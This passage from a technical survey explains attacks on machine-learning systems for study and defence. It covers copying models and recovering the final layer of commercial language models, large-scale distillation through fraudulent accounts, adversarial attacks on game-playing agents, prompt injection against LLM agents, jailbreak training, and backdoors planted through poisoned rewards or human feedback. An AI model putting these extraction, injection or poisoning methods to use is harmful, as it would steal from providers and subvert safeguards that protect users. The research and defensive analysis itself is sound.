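| BigML, decision tree | Credit risk | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML, decision tree | Steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

All four copies matched the originals on every input tested. The two attacks on Amazon cost $0.07 and $0.15. The researchers attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts, and they learned each model's type from the services or their documentation. A real attacker might have to try several types.

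A service that returns only labels can still be copied, but this takes more queries than when it also returns scores. A label shows which side of the boundary an input is on but gives no equation. The attacker can look for points close to the boundary, as Lowd and Meek did with spam filters. For two-class models, this took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with scores. A method that needs fewer queries trains a local model on the labels collected so far, queries the inputs for which this model's predictions are least certain, and retrains. It took 827 queries on average to produce copies that agreed with the target on more than 99% of inputs. With more classes, the average rose to 26,000 queries, about 100 times as many as with scores.

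A copy can also reduce the number of queries needed for attacks on privacy. The black-box attack by Fredrikson and colleagues took about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one face, so reconstructing the faces of all 40 people the classifier recognized would have taken about 800,000. Tramèr and colleagues copied the classifier with 41,216 queries and ran the reconstruction on their copy. The resulting faces looked the same as those from the original.

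### Same parameters, same answers or similar accuracy

In the two-feature example, the attacker recovers the model's parameters. A copy can also have different parameters but give the same answers on every input. For instance, reordering a network's hidden neurons changes its list of parameters but none of its answers. A looser copy does the same task about as well as the original but makes different mistakes. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of inputs.

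A copy's "fidelity", or how often it agrees with the target model, depends on the inputs used to test it. One copy of a decision tree for detecting spam agreed with the original on 100% of randomly generated inputs but only 87.2% of real data. The attack had presumably missed branches that real emails reach but random inputs rarely do.

Researchers have extracted nearly exact copies of small networks by measuring how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains why this fails on commercial language models. Text inputs can't be changed by tiny amounts, the services return outputs with limited precision, and the models are much larger and contain components that the methods can't handle.

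Attackers therefore usually copy a deep network by training a new one, $f_v$, on the victim's answers:

$$\min_v \sum_i \ell\big(f_v(x_i),\, f_w(x_i)\big)$$

This is ordinary supervised training with the victim model supplying the labels. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's design or have its training data, and pays for queries instead of paying people to label examples. For a language model, $x_i$ is a prompt and the label is the reply. The new model may perform well on the tasks the prompts covered but differ widely from the victim on other tasks. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) reviewed more than 100 papers on stealing models and preventing it, and found that the vast majority of attacks train a substitute this way.

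### What explanations add

Some services explain their predictions, for example by telling a rejected loan applicant what would have to change. In their *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday compare 13 studies that use such explanations to copy models.

One type of explanation gives the gradient of the output with respect to each feature. In the two-feature model, the gradient of the log-odds is (1, −2) everywhere, so a single explanation reveals both weights, and the score that comes with it gives the bias. In one experiment with a network that recognised handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries for gradients, compared with 1,000 for labels. On CIFAR-10, gradients reduced the number of queries needed for 81% accuracy from 20 million to 2.5 million, which would still be expensive on many services.

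A counterfactual explanation gives a similar input that would have received a different answer, such as the same loan application with a higher income. This input is close to the decision boundary, so the attacker gets such a point without the search that a label-only attack needs. One attack used 1,000 such queries to produce a copy that agreed with an income classifier about 93% of the time. In another, the attacker asks for the counterfactual of a counterfactual, which gives a point on each side of the boundary. Giving an applicant several different counterfactuals shows them more ways to qualify but also exposes more of the boundary.

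Other kinds of explanation help an attacker much less. Scores for the importance of single pixels, for example, were not informative enough to guide an attack on an image classifier. Query counts can also overstate how much computation explanations save, because a service may run its model many times to produce one explanation. Switching explanations off removes only part of the risk, since an attacker can construct approximate ones from ordinary predictions. In one study, generating counterfactuals with differential privacy lowered the copies' agreement with the target towards the level without explanations. However, noisier counterfactuals also give applicants less reliable advice.

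### The last layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can still recover some parameters of a commercial language model exactly enough to be useful for analysis. The last layer of such a model converts $h$ internal numbers into a logit for each of the $l$ tokens in its vocabulary:

$$z = W\,g(p)$$

Here $g(p)$ is the list of internal numbers for a prompt $p$, and $W$ is a table with $l$ rows and $h$ columns. The width $h$ is usually a few thousand, while $l$ is in the tens of thousands or more.

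Suppose there are three tokens and one internal number, and $W$ is the column (1, 2, −1). The logits must be a multiple of that column, such as (2, 4, −2) or (3, 6, −3). Anyone who sees both answers can tell that the width is 1, because the answers lie on one line. The answers also reveal the line's direction, but not the scale of $W$.

The attacker collects the logits for $n$ prompts as the columns of a matrix $Q = WH$, where $H$ contains the internal numbers for each prompt. $Q$ can have at most $h$ independent columns, so once $n$ exceeds $h$, every new answer is a combination of earlier ones. Rounding errors make this only approximately true, so the attacker computes the singular values of $Q$, which measure how much the answers vary in each independent direction, and looks for a sudden drop. For an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values.

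The same calculation gives the final layer as $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. An attacker can't determine $G$ from the logits, because $(WG)(G^{-1}H) = WH$ produces the same answers.

Commercial services didn't return all the logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to chosen tokens to steer the output. A large bias $B$ pushes any token $i$ into the top five. If $R$ is the token that was originally most likely, the reported log-probabilities $y$ give

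$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Each query reveals four such differences, and the attacker repeats this until the table is complete.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

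OpenAI approved the experiment, confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish two of them. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding log-probabilities alone wouldn't be enough, because as long as customers can add biases, an attacker can find the logits by checking which token ranks first. This takes 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25.

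The final layer is a small part of the model. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, it holds 4,096 × 32,000 numbers, or about 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the next layer and no immediate practical harm from this one being copied. But the width gives a rough idea of a model's total size, which developers often keep secret.

### Distillation through paid accounts

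Training a model on another model's answers, usually called distillation, became a subject of international dispute in 2026. The term also covers developers' routine practice of training small models on the output of their own large ones.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, and it describes resellers that spread requests over many accounts, in one case more than 20,000 at once. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces data for training a model to reason. Others asked it to grade answers, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee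 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts against Gemini.

Anthropic published larger figures in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table gives the September figures as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Anthropic's report | Company | Exchanges attributed to it | Period |
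|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given |
| February | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | not given |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million | not given |
| September | Alibaba | over 151 million | May–July |
| September | Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May–July |
| September | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | June–July |

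Some of these exchanges may not have been training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as those of its own model, Kimi.

The US government also made accusations. In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3 (Gokce, *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*, 2026). *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It also alleges that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

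Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, request data and, in some cases, other firms' observations, but it competes with those companies and supports restrictions on chip exports to China. The advisory also dates DeepSeek's use of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before their releases in August and September 2025.

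The accused companies have said little in public. On July 19, Воробьева (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in *В Китае отвергли обвинения в незаконной дистилляции ИИ-технологий* that they had given no official reply. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba didn't respond to a request for comment in June.

China's government has answered more forcefully. Its commerce ministry calls the accusations groundless, describes distillation as a common and neutral technique, and says some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* objects that the advisory gave no evidence.

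Some American commentators also consider distillation ordinary practice. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) cites Elon Musk's court testimony that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Sokhansanj argues that "theft" is the wrong word, because a distiller never obtains the parameters or code, and anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. Using false identities or evading bans, however, may break US computer fraud law.

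Anthropic's September allegations weaken two of the supporting points Sokhansanj made in July. The first was that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges might be just normal industry practice, which is harder to argue for the 12.1 million in two weeks that Anthropic now alleges. The second was that there was no evidence that distillers had obtained hidden reasoning. Such evidence would strengthen a trade secret claim, and Anthropic now alleges that Moonshot got past the protections on Claude's reasoning.

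Sokhansanj's main question, how much distillation contributes to the Chinese models, remains open, and counting exchanges can't answer it. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data and compare the results.

### Defences and honest customers

Rounding the scores is the simplest defence against solving for parameters. If the service in the two-feature example rounds to one decimal place, the attacker calculates weights of 0.85 and −2.20 instead of 1 and −2, which is still fairly close. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on attacks against multiclass logistic regression. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attacks but left them far more efficient than attacks using labels alone. At two places, customers who rank cases by risk would lose some useful detail, since 0.971 and 0.974 both become 0.97.

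Differential privacy doesn't stop an attacker from solving for the parameters, because it protects only individual training records.

For language models, removing the option to bias tokens would stop the attack on the final layer, but some customers use that option to control the format or content of the output. A list of forbidden tokens would meet some of those needs without enabling the attack. Adding enough noise to the logits also works, but it makes the probabilities less useful. Carlini and colleagues also suggest adding columns to $W$ that barely affect the model's answers, to make the model look wider than it is, but this only disguises the width.

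Rate limits do little to protect small models from copying, because many honest customers send more than the 1,485 queries an attack can take. They are also a poor defense against distillation, which can be spread across many accounts. Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, so a per-account limit strict enough to hinder distillation would also restrict programmers who use the model all day. A limit shared across accounts would require the provider to keep and compare records of everyone's queries, which creates a privacy risk.

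Providers can monitor queries for patterns across accounts. In Anthropic's example, a request for careful data analysis looks harmless on its own but becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, though a company that has just bought a subscription for a large project might do the same. Anthropic has tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, which burdens groups that often have little time or money for paperwork.

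A watermark helps the owner recognise a copy afterwards. For instance, the service can slightly alter a small share of its answers, record them, and check whether a suspected copy repeats the alterations. Honest customers also receive some of the altered answers, and a distiller may remove the watermark by rewriting the answers before training. Oliynyk and colleagues class both watermarking and monitoring as ways to detect an attack rather than prevent it.

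The September advisory goes further and recommends subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful to them. It also warns that distillers already test the quality of the data they collect to detect such measures. An honest customer under suspicion is less likely to run those tests, and so may never find out that the answers are slightly worse, whereas a blocked customer can complain.

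## Game-playing agents: how the attacks change in reinforcement learning

Most models in the earlier cases answer one input at a time, and the answer has no effect on the next input. When a program plays a video game, each move affects what it sees next, so a single bad move can lead to a series of situations it handles badly.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step $t$, the agent is in a state $s_t$, such as the positions of the ball and paddles in Pong, and chooses an action $a_t$, such as moving its paddle up. The environment, here the game, returns a reward $r_t$ and a new state. In Pong, the reward is +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

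The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. An episode is one complete game or task, and a trajectory is the record of its states, actions and rewards. The agent often receives only an observation, such as the last few screens, rather than the full state.

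Some algorithms, such as deep Q-networks (DQN), train a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing well afterwards. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Other algorithms train the policy directly by raising the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected.

Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stress two differences between reinforcement learning and supervised learning. An agent makes a sequence of decisions instead of a single prediction, and it generates its training data through its own behaviour, while a classifier usually learns from a fixed data set. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, add that nobody tells the agent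 which action is correct in a given state. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it causes a wrong label, but the damage to an agent has to be measured in lost reward.

The sequence matters because errors accumulate. Suppose an attack gives the agent a 1% chance of a fatal error at each of 200 steps, and the steps are independent. The chance of at least one fatal error is then

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

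Both assumptions are crude. The risk is rarely the same at every step. In Pong, for example, the paddle's movement hardly matters while the ball is far away. If the same average risk came from four critical steps with a 50% chance of error each, the chance of failure would be $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 94%. Errors are also rarely independent. Suppose 1% of starting positions lead to errors at every step and the other 99% lead to none. The average risk per step is still 1%, but only 1% of episodes fail. But a harmless error can also take the agent into states that were rare in training, where it is more likely to make another error.

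### Altered screens

The most direct evasion attack changes what the agent observes. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) attacked agents that played four Atari games, including Pong and Space Invaders. It used FGSM, the one-step gradient attack on image classifiers. Since no state has a correct label, the attack treated the agent's preferred action as the label and changed the screen to make that action less likely.

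Changing each pixel by 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the score by half or more. The agents were extremely fragile, but this change is about a quarter of one brightness level on an ordinary screen with 256 levels, so a camera or a normal image file would round it away. An attacker could deliver it only by tampering with the numbers inside the program. Larger changes to a few pixels don't have this limitation. In one example, the attack drew a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real one.

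Changes computed for one agent also lowered the score of another trained on the same game, even with a different algorithm, although they did less damage than changes computed for the target itself. This transfer was not guaranteed, because agents that learn the same game by trial and error see different training data.

Huang and colleagues altered every screen. Lin and colleagues attacked only when the choice of action seemed to matter, which they measured by the gap between the agent's most and least preferred actions:

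$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s_t) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s_t)$$

When the gap $c$ exceeded a threshold, the attack altered the screen to make the agent take its least preferred action. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking all of them. The gap is only a rough guide to which steps matter, since an agent can be confident about a move that makes little difference. According to Ilahi and colleagues, a later method that predicted the damage from each possible attack needed to alter only one or two steps in Pong, Breakout and a driving game.

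An attacker can also lead the agent to a chosen state. Lin and colleagues trained a model to predict future screens, used its predictions to plan actions that would end near the target, and altered each screen so that the agent took the next planned action. The attack replanned after every step in case the agent had taken a different action. It reached the target within 40 steps more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in the other two, which had many randomly moving enemies and where the predictions were less accurate. The researchers generated the targets by playing random actions, so the success rate applies to states that are fairly easy to reach and may be lower for a specific disastrous state.

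When agents work as a team, an attacker can target just one of them. Ilahi and colleagues describe an attack that altered the observations of only one member of a team playing the strategy game StarCraft II. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%.

### Defending what the agent sees

Finding the best sequence of altered observations is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's action is the false observation, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Some defences therefore alternate between training an attacker and training the agent, which extends adversarial training to whole episodes. Others penalise the policy if its action probabilities change much when the observation changes slightly. Sun and Zheng (2024) argue in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* that these penalties give too little protection against strong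 attacks, and that training both an attacker and an agent takes too much computation in large environments.

Their own agent assumes that the observation $\tilde{s}$ may be false by up to the attacker's budget and chooses the action with the best worst case:

$$\pi(\tilde{s}) = \arg\max_a \; \min_{\bar{s} \,:\, \|\bar{s} - \tilde{s}\| \le \varepsilon} Q(\bar{s}, a)$$

The agent can also use earlier observations to rule out possible states, which a classifier of single images cannot do. Suppose a robot's position sensor may be wrong by up to 2 metres and reads 10, so the robot is between 8 and 12. It moves forward 1 metre, which puts it between 9 and 13. If the sensor now reads 13, the robot must be between 11 and 15. Only positions from 11 to 13 fit both readings, so the uncertainty has fallen from 4 metres to 2. The sequence of steps therefore helps the defender as well as the attacker.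 Sun and Zheng leave open whether a strong attacker could manipulate the agent's record of possible states.

A newer defence estimates the effect of an attack from games the agent has already played. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, first compute how far an attack within the budget could shift the policy's output at each step, which gives a worst-case policy $\pi^{\text{wc}}$. They then weight each recorded trajectory by how much more or less likely that policy would be to produce it:

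$$\rho = \prod_{k} \frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}$$

The weighted average reward estimates how the agent would do under attack, without new games or a second network. However, each trajectory's weight is a product over its steps, so it can shrink or grow quickly. If an attack lowers the probability of each recorded action from 0.9 to 0.8, a trajectory of 20 steps gets a weight of about 0.09. A few trajectories with large weights can also dominate the estimate. To limit these problems, the method works on short stretches of each trajectory and raises the attacker's budget gradually during training.

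In tests on simulated robots, this defence had the best worst-case performance of those compared. The test method may matter more than the ranking. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, whereas earlier studies had used between 30 and 200. They found that the settings that produced the strongest attacker against one agent were often ineffective against another. An agent can therefore seem robust only because nobody tuned an attacker for it, much as masked gradients made some image classifiers seem robust.

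These robots are simulated, and the attack changes their joint readings directly. To do the same to a physical robot, an attacker would need access to its sensors or to the connection that carries their data.

### Opponents that win by their moves

An attacker usually can't edit another agent's observations but may be able to act within its view. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed that this can be enough for an attack. They attacked agents controlling simulated humanoid robots in games such as sumo wrestling and penalty shootouts. The agents had learned by self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself or of a similar opponent.

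If the victim's policy $\pi_v$ stays fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. The transition function of the attacker's one-player game is

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_v} \pi_v(a_v \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_v)$$

where $a_\alpha$ and $a_v$ are the two players' actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then find a policy that beats this particular victim. The attacker needs to play against the victim many times but doesn't need its parameters. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victims' training.

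In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The attacker played the blocker and never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

| Runner | Games won by a normal blocker | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Unable to see the blocker | 78% | 1% |
| Retrained against both kinds of blocker | 57% | about 10% |

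The second row is the best evidence for how the attack works. A runner that can't see its opponent does worse against a normal blocker but almost always beats the attacker, so the attacker must win through what the runner sees. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so surprise alone doesn't explain the attacker's wins.

Retraining protected the runner against that attacker, but when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, the new attacker won at least as often as the first had. The new attacker used a different method, tripping the runner, which suggests that retraining had removed at least the first weakness.

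The method had limits. In sumo wrestling, where a player that falls loses, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. It won 88% of games against one victim but only 62% and 45% against two others, a lower rate than normal opponents achieved. It also did badly when the wrestlers had simpler, four-legged bodies, perhaps because the attacker then controlled fewer of the numbers that the victim observed.

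### Beating a superhuman Go program

Those robots were not especially good at their games, so they may have failed simply because they played weakly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this possibility on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and its strength depends on the number of search steps, or "visits", it makes per move.

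A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attack exploited this. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass while behind on points under the rules used for computer Go. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

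A second attacker, trained against the version with the rule, lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo already plays well above the level of the best human players. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

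The attacking program played Go poorly enough to lose to amateurs, but it had found one weakness in KataGo's play, with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It needed to query KataGo's network during training and play, but people can carry out the attack without doing so. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the program's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. Others used the same idea to beat several other Go programs.

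KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the improved program at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences, each against newly trained attackers.

| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by a new cyclic attacker |
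|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on cyclic positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows use different amounts of search, so the percentages don't rank the defences precisely. Attacks took more computation against all three defences, and the attackers' win rates were lower than the original 97%. Yet the new attacks were mostly variations on the same ring, with differences that people handle easily. Another attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits with a trick that involved no ring.

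The transformer also failed, even though it can relate distant points on the board directly. This counts against an earlier suggestion by KataGo's developer that Go programs misjudged large rings because their convolutional networks build up a view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues now think self-play is the likely cause, since an agent that meets only opponents like itself may never see the positions that would expose its mistake. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers significantly reduced the cyclic attack's success from an average of 70.44%, though Tseng and colleagues note that it remained vulnerable.

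In the nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the program to resist them. Faster ways of finding varied attacks might therefore change the outcome, and the experiments don't prove that a robust Go program is impossible.

Work on other games has produced similar results. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an exploiter against fixed policies from several methods, some of which train against varied opponents. Policies trained against varied opponents were harder to exploit, but the exploiter still learned to beat every policy more than half the time. In a digital card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents that were closely matched head to head differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to beat them. That gap comes from one training run per agent, but it is large enough to suggest that ordinary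 tournaments are a poor test of robustness.

### Agents built on language models

A language model that uses tools also has a policy. It observes instructions, web pages and the results of its earlier actions, then chooses its next action, such as sending an email or editing a file. In the indirect prompt injection described earlier, an outsider plants instructions in a web page and so changes the agent's observations through the environment, as the fallen robot did.

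*AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that rewrites such injected instructions until they get past whatever defence is in place. If a developer trains a detector on its attacks, it can search again for wording that the new detector misses. The paper argues that any defence based on recognising malicious text is at a disadvantage, because the attacker can always adapt to the latest version. The most robust defences in its tests, CaMeL and ROPE, instead restrict where the inputs to each tool may come from. For instance, a rule might prevent the agent from sending an email to an address found in a web page. KataGo's rule against early passing worked because it also blocked a harmful action regardless of what led to it. Neither rule protects against attacks that don't need the blocked action.

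Developers can also train a model against an attacker that also learns. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained one language model to write jailbreaks and another to resist them. For a Qwen model, this cut the success rate of PAIR, an automated attack that writes readable prompts, from 45.0% to 7.2%. The success rate of GCG, which uses gradients and tends to produce nonsense strings, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%, slightly worse than the 23.4% achieved by a rival defence. The training therefore helped most against attacks similar to those the model had trained on. The jailbreak writer trained alongside the model succeeded 11.3% of the time, but the experience with Go suggests that a new attacker trained against the finished model would be a harder test.

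### Poisoned rewards and environments

Rewards do roughly the job that labels do in supervised learning, so false rewards are the natural counterpart of false labels. The difference is that a reward affects decisions made long before it arrives. Suppose a robot at a junction can turn right for an immediate reward of 3, or turn left and receive a reward of 10 after ten more steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the left turn is worth

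$$0.9^{10} \times 10 \approx 3.5$$

so the robot learns to turn left. If an attacker lowers the final reward from 10 to 8, the left turn is worth only about 2.8, and the robot learns to turn right. The attacker has changed the decision at the junction without altering any data recorded there.

Because the agent collects its own data, the damage can also outlast the attack. Once the robot prefers the right turn, it seldom goes left and gathers little evidence that would correct the mistake. An attacker who watches the agent learn can exploit this. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, proved that under mild conditions an attack that adapts to the agent's progress can impose a chosen policy in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states. Attacks that ignore the agent's progress can need exponentially many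 steps. They also derived a threshold for the size of the false rewards, below which no such attack can succeed.

An attacker can change the transitions instead of the rewards. If the attacker makes the left-hand corridor slippery during training, so that the robot reaches the end only half the time, the left turn is worth about 1.7 and the robot again learns to turn right. Every entry in the training record is accurate, so checking for false values would find nothing. But the training environment differs from the one where the robot will work. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) describes how to find the least noticeable change to rewards or transitions that makes a chosen policy optimal.

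Backdoors work in agents much as they do in road-sign classifiers. *TrojDRL* (2019) planted them in Atari agents by adding a small pattern to some training screens and altering the corresponding rewards, and sometimes the actions. Altering 0.025% of the training data was enough to plant a backdoor. In a two-player game, the trigger can be a series of moves, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the screen. *BACKDOORL* (2021) trained agents to play normally until their opponent made certain movements, after which the agents won 17% to 37% less often.

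Reinforcement learning does not reliably remove a backdoor planted earlier, as the tests by Hu and colleagues on computer-operating agents showed.

### Corrupted human feedback

No program can score how helpful or harmless an answer is as easily as it scores Pong, so developers of language models often ask people to compare pairs of answers. They train a reward model $R$ to predict these choices:

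$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a) - R(b))}}$$

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that $R$ scores highly. Someone who compares answers dishonestly can therefore influence the rewards for many answers that nobody has rated.

Reversing some choices without a trigger has little effect. If 95% of comparisons favour refusing a dangerous request and an attacker's 5% favour answering it, the formula gives refusal a lead of $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9, and the language model still learns to refuse. But if the attacker uses a rare word as a trigger, and that word appears only in the attacker's comparisons, all the evidence about prompts with that word favours the harmful answer.

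Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested this in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons badly misled the reward model when the trigger was present, but the backdoor carried over to the language model only when they poisoned about 5%. The extra stage of training therefore gave some protection, and 5% is a lot for one dishonest worker to poison in a large project. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors in ordinary fine-tuning need a nearly constant number of examples regardless of the data set's size, but they didn't test human feedback, so it is unclear whether the 5% would fall in a larger data set.

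### What a policy reveals

Ilahi and colleagues distinguish active attacks, which change an agent's behaviour, from passive attacks, which gather information about its model, reward function or other parts of the system. An attacker can use a passive attack to prepare an active one. In an example Ilahi and colleagues describe, an attacker built a replica of a DQN, computed altered screens on the replica and used them on the original, with a success rate of 70%.

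A policy can also reveal where it was trained. A robot trained to move through a home behaves differently at a doorway than at a wall, so its behaviour carries information about the floor plan. In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched for the layouts that best explained the behaviour of trained agents in simple grid worlds. They also trained shadow policies on candidate layouts, much like the shadow models in membership inference. For one type of agent, they recovered 95.83% of the floor plan on average. Real homes vary far more than these grids, so the result shows that such a leak is possible but is weak evidence about commercial robots.

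Recovering the reward function from behaviour is the subject of inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers developed mainly to help machines learn from demonstrations. An attacker could use it to discover, for example, how a trading agent weighs profit against risk. The answer is never unique. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does replacing the reward with

$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

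for any function $\Phi$ of the state, because over an episode the added terms cancel except at the start and end. The attacker is in a similar position to someone who has extracted the last layer of a language model only up to an unknown matrix. The recovered function may still be good enough to predict what the agent will do.

Membership inference on agents usually targets a whole trajectory, such as one patient's course of treatment, and combines weak evidence from each step. If each of 200 steps were 1.05 times as likely for a member as for a non-member, and the steps were independent, the combined ratio would be $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. But steps in a trajectory are strongly correlated, and if the 200 held only as much information as ten independent ones, the ratio would be about 1.6. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*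 (Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues, 2021) reported more than 84% accuracy for single trajectories and more than 97% for groups of them on simulated robots. These are averages, so they don't show how many people an attack could identify with confidence. Differential privacy can limit the leak if the developer treats the whole trajectory as one record.

### Comparison with supervised learning

The table sorts the attacks and defences in this section by how closely they match those on classifiers and other supervised models.

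| Family | Carries over | Needs adapting | No supervised counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Gradient attacks on observations; transfer between models; defences that fail against newly trained attackers | Measuring damage by lost reward; choosing which steps to attack; adversarial training over whole episodes | Luring an agent to a chosen state; opponents that win by legal moves; using past observations to detect false ones |
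| Poisoning | Backdoors with a visible trigger | False labels, which become false rewards or corrupted preferences | Altered transitions; poison that changes what data the agent collects next; triggers made of an opponent's moves |
| Inference | Copying a model from its answers; shadow models | Membership of whole trajectories; reconstruction of the training environment instead of training records | Recovering the reward function from behaviour |
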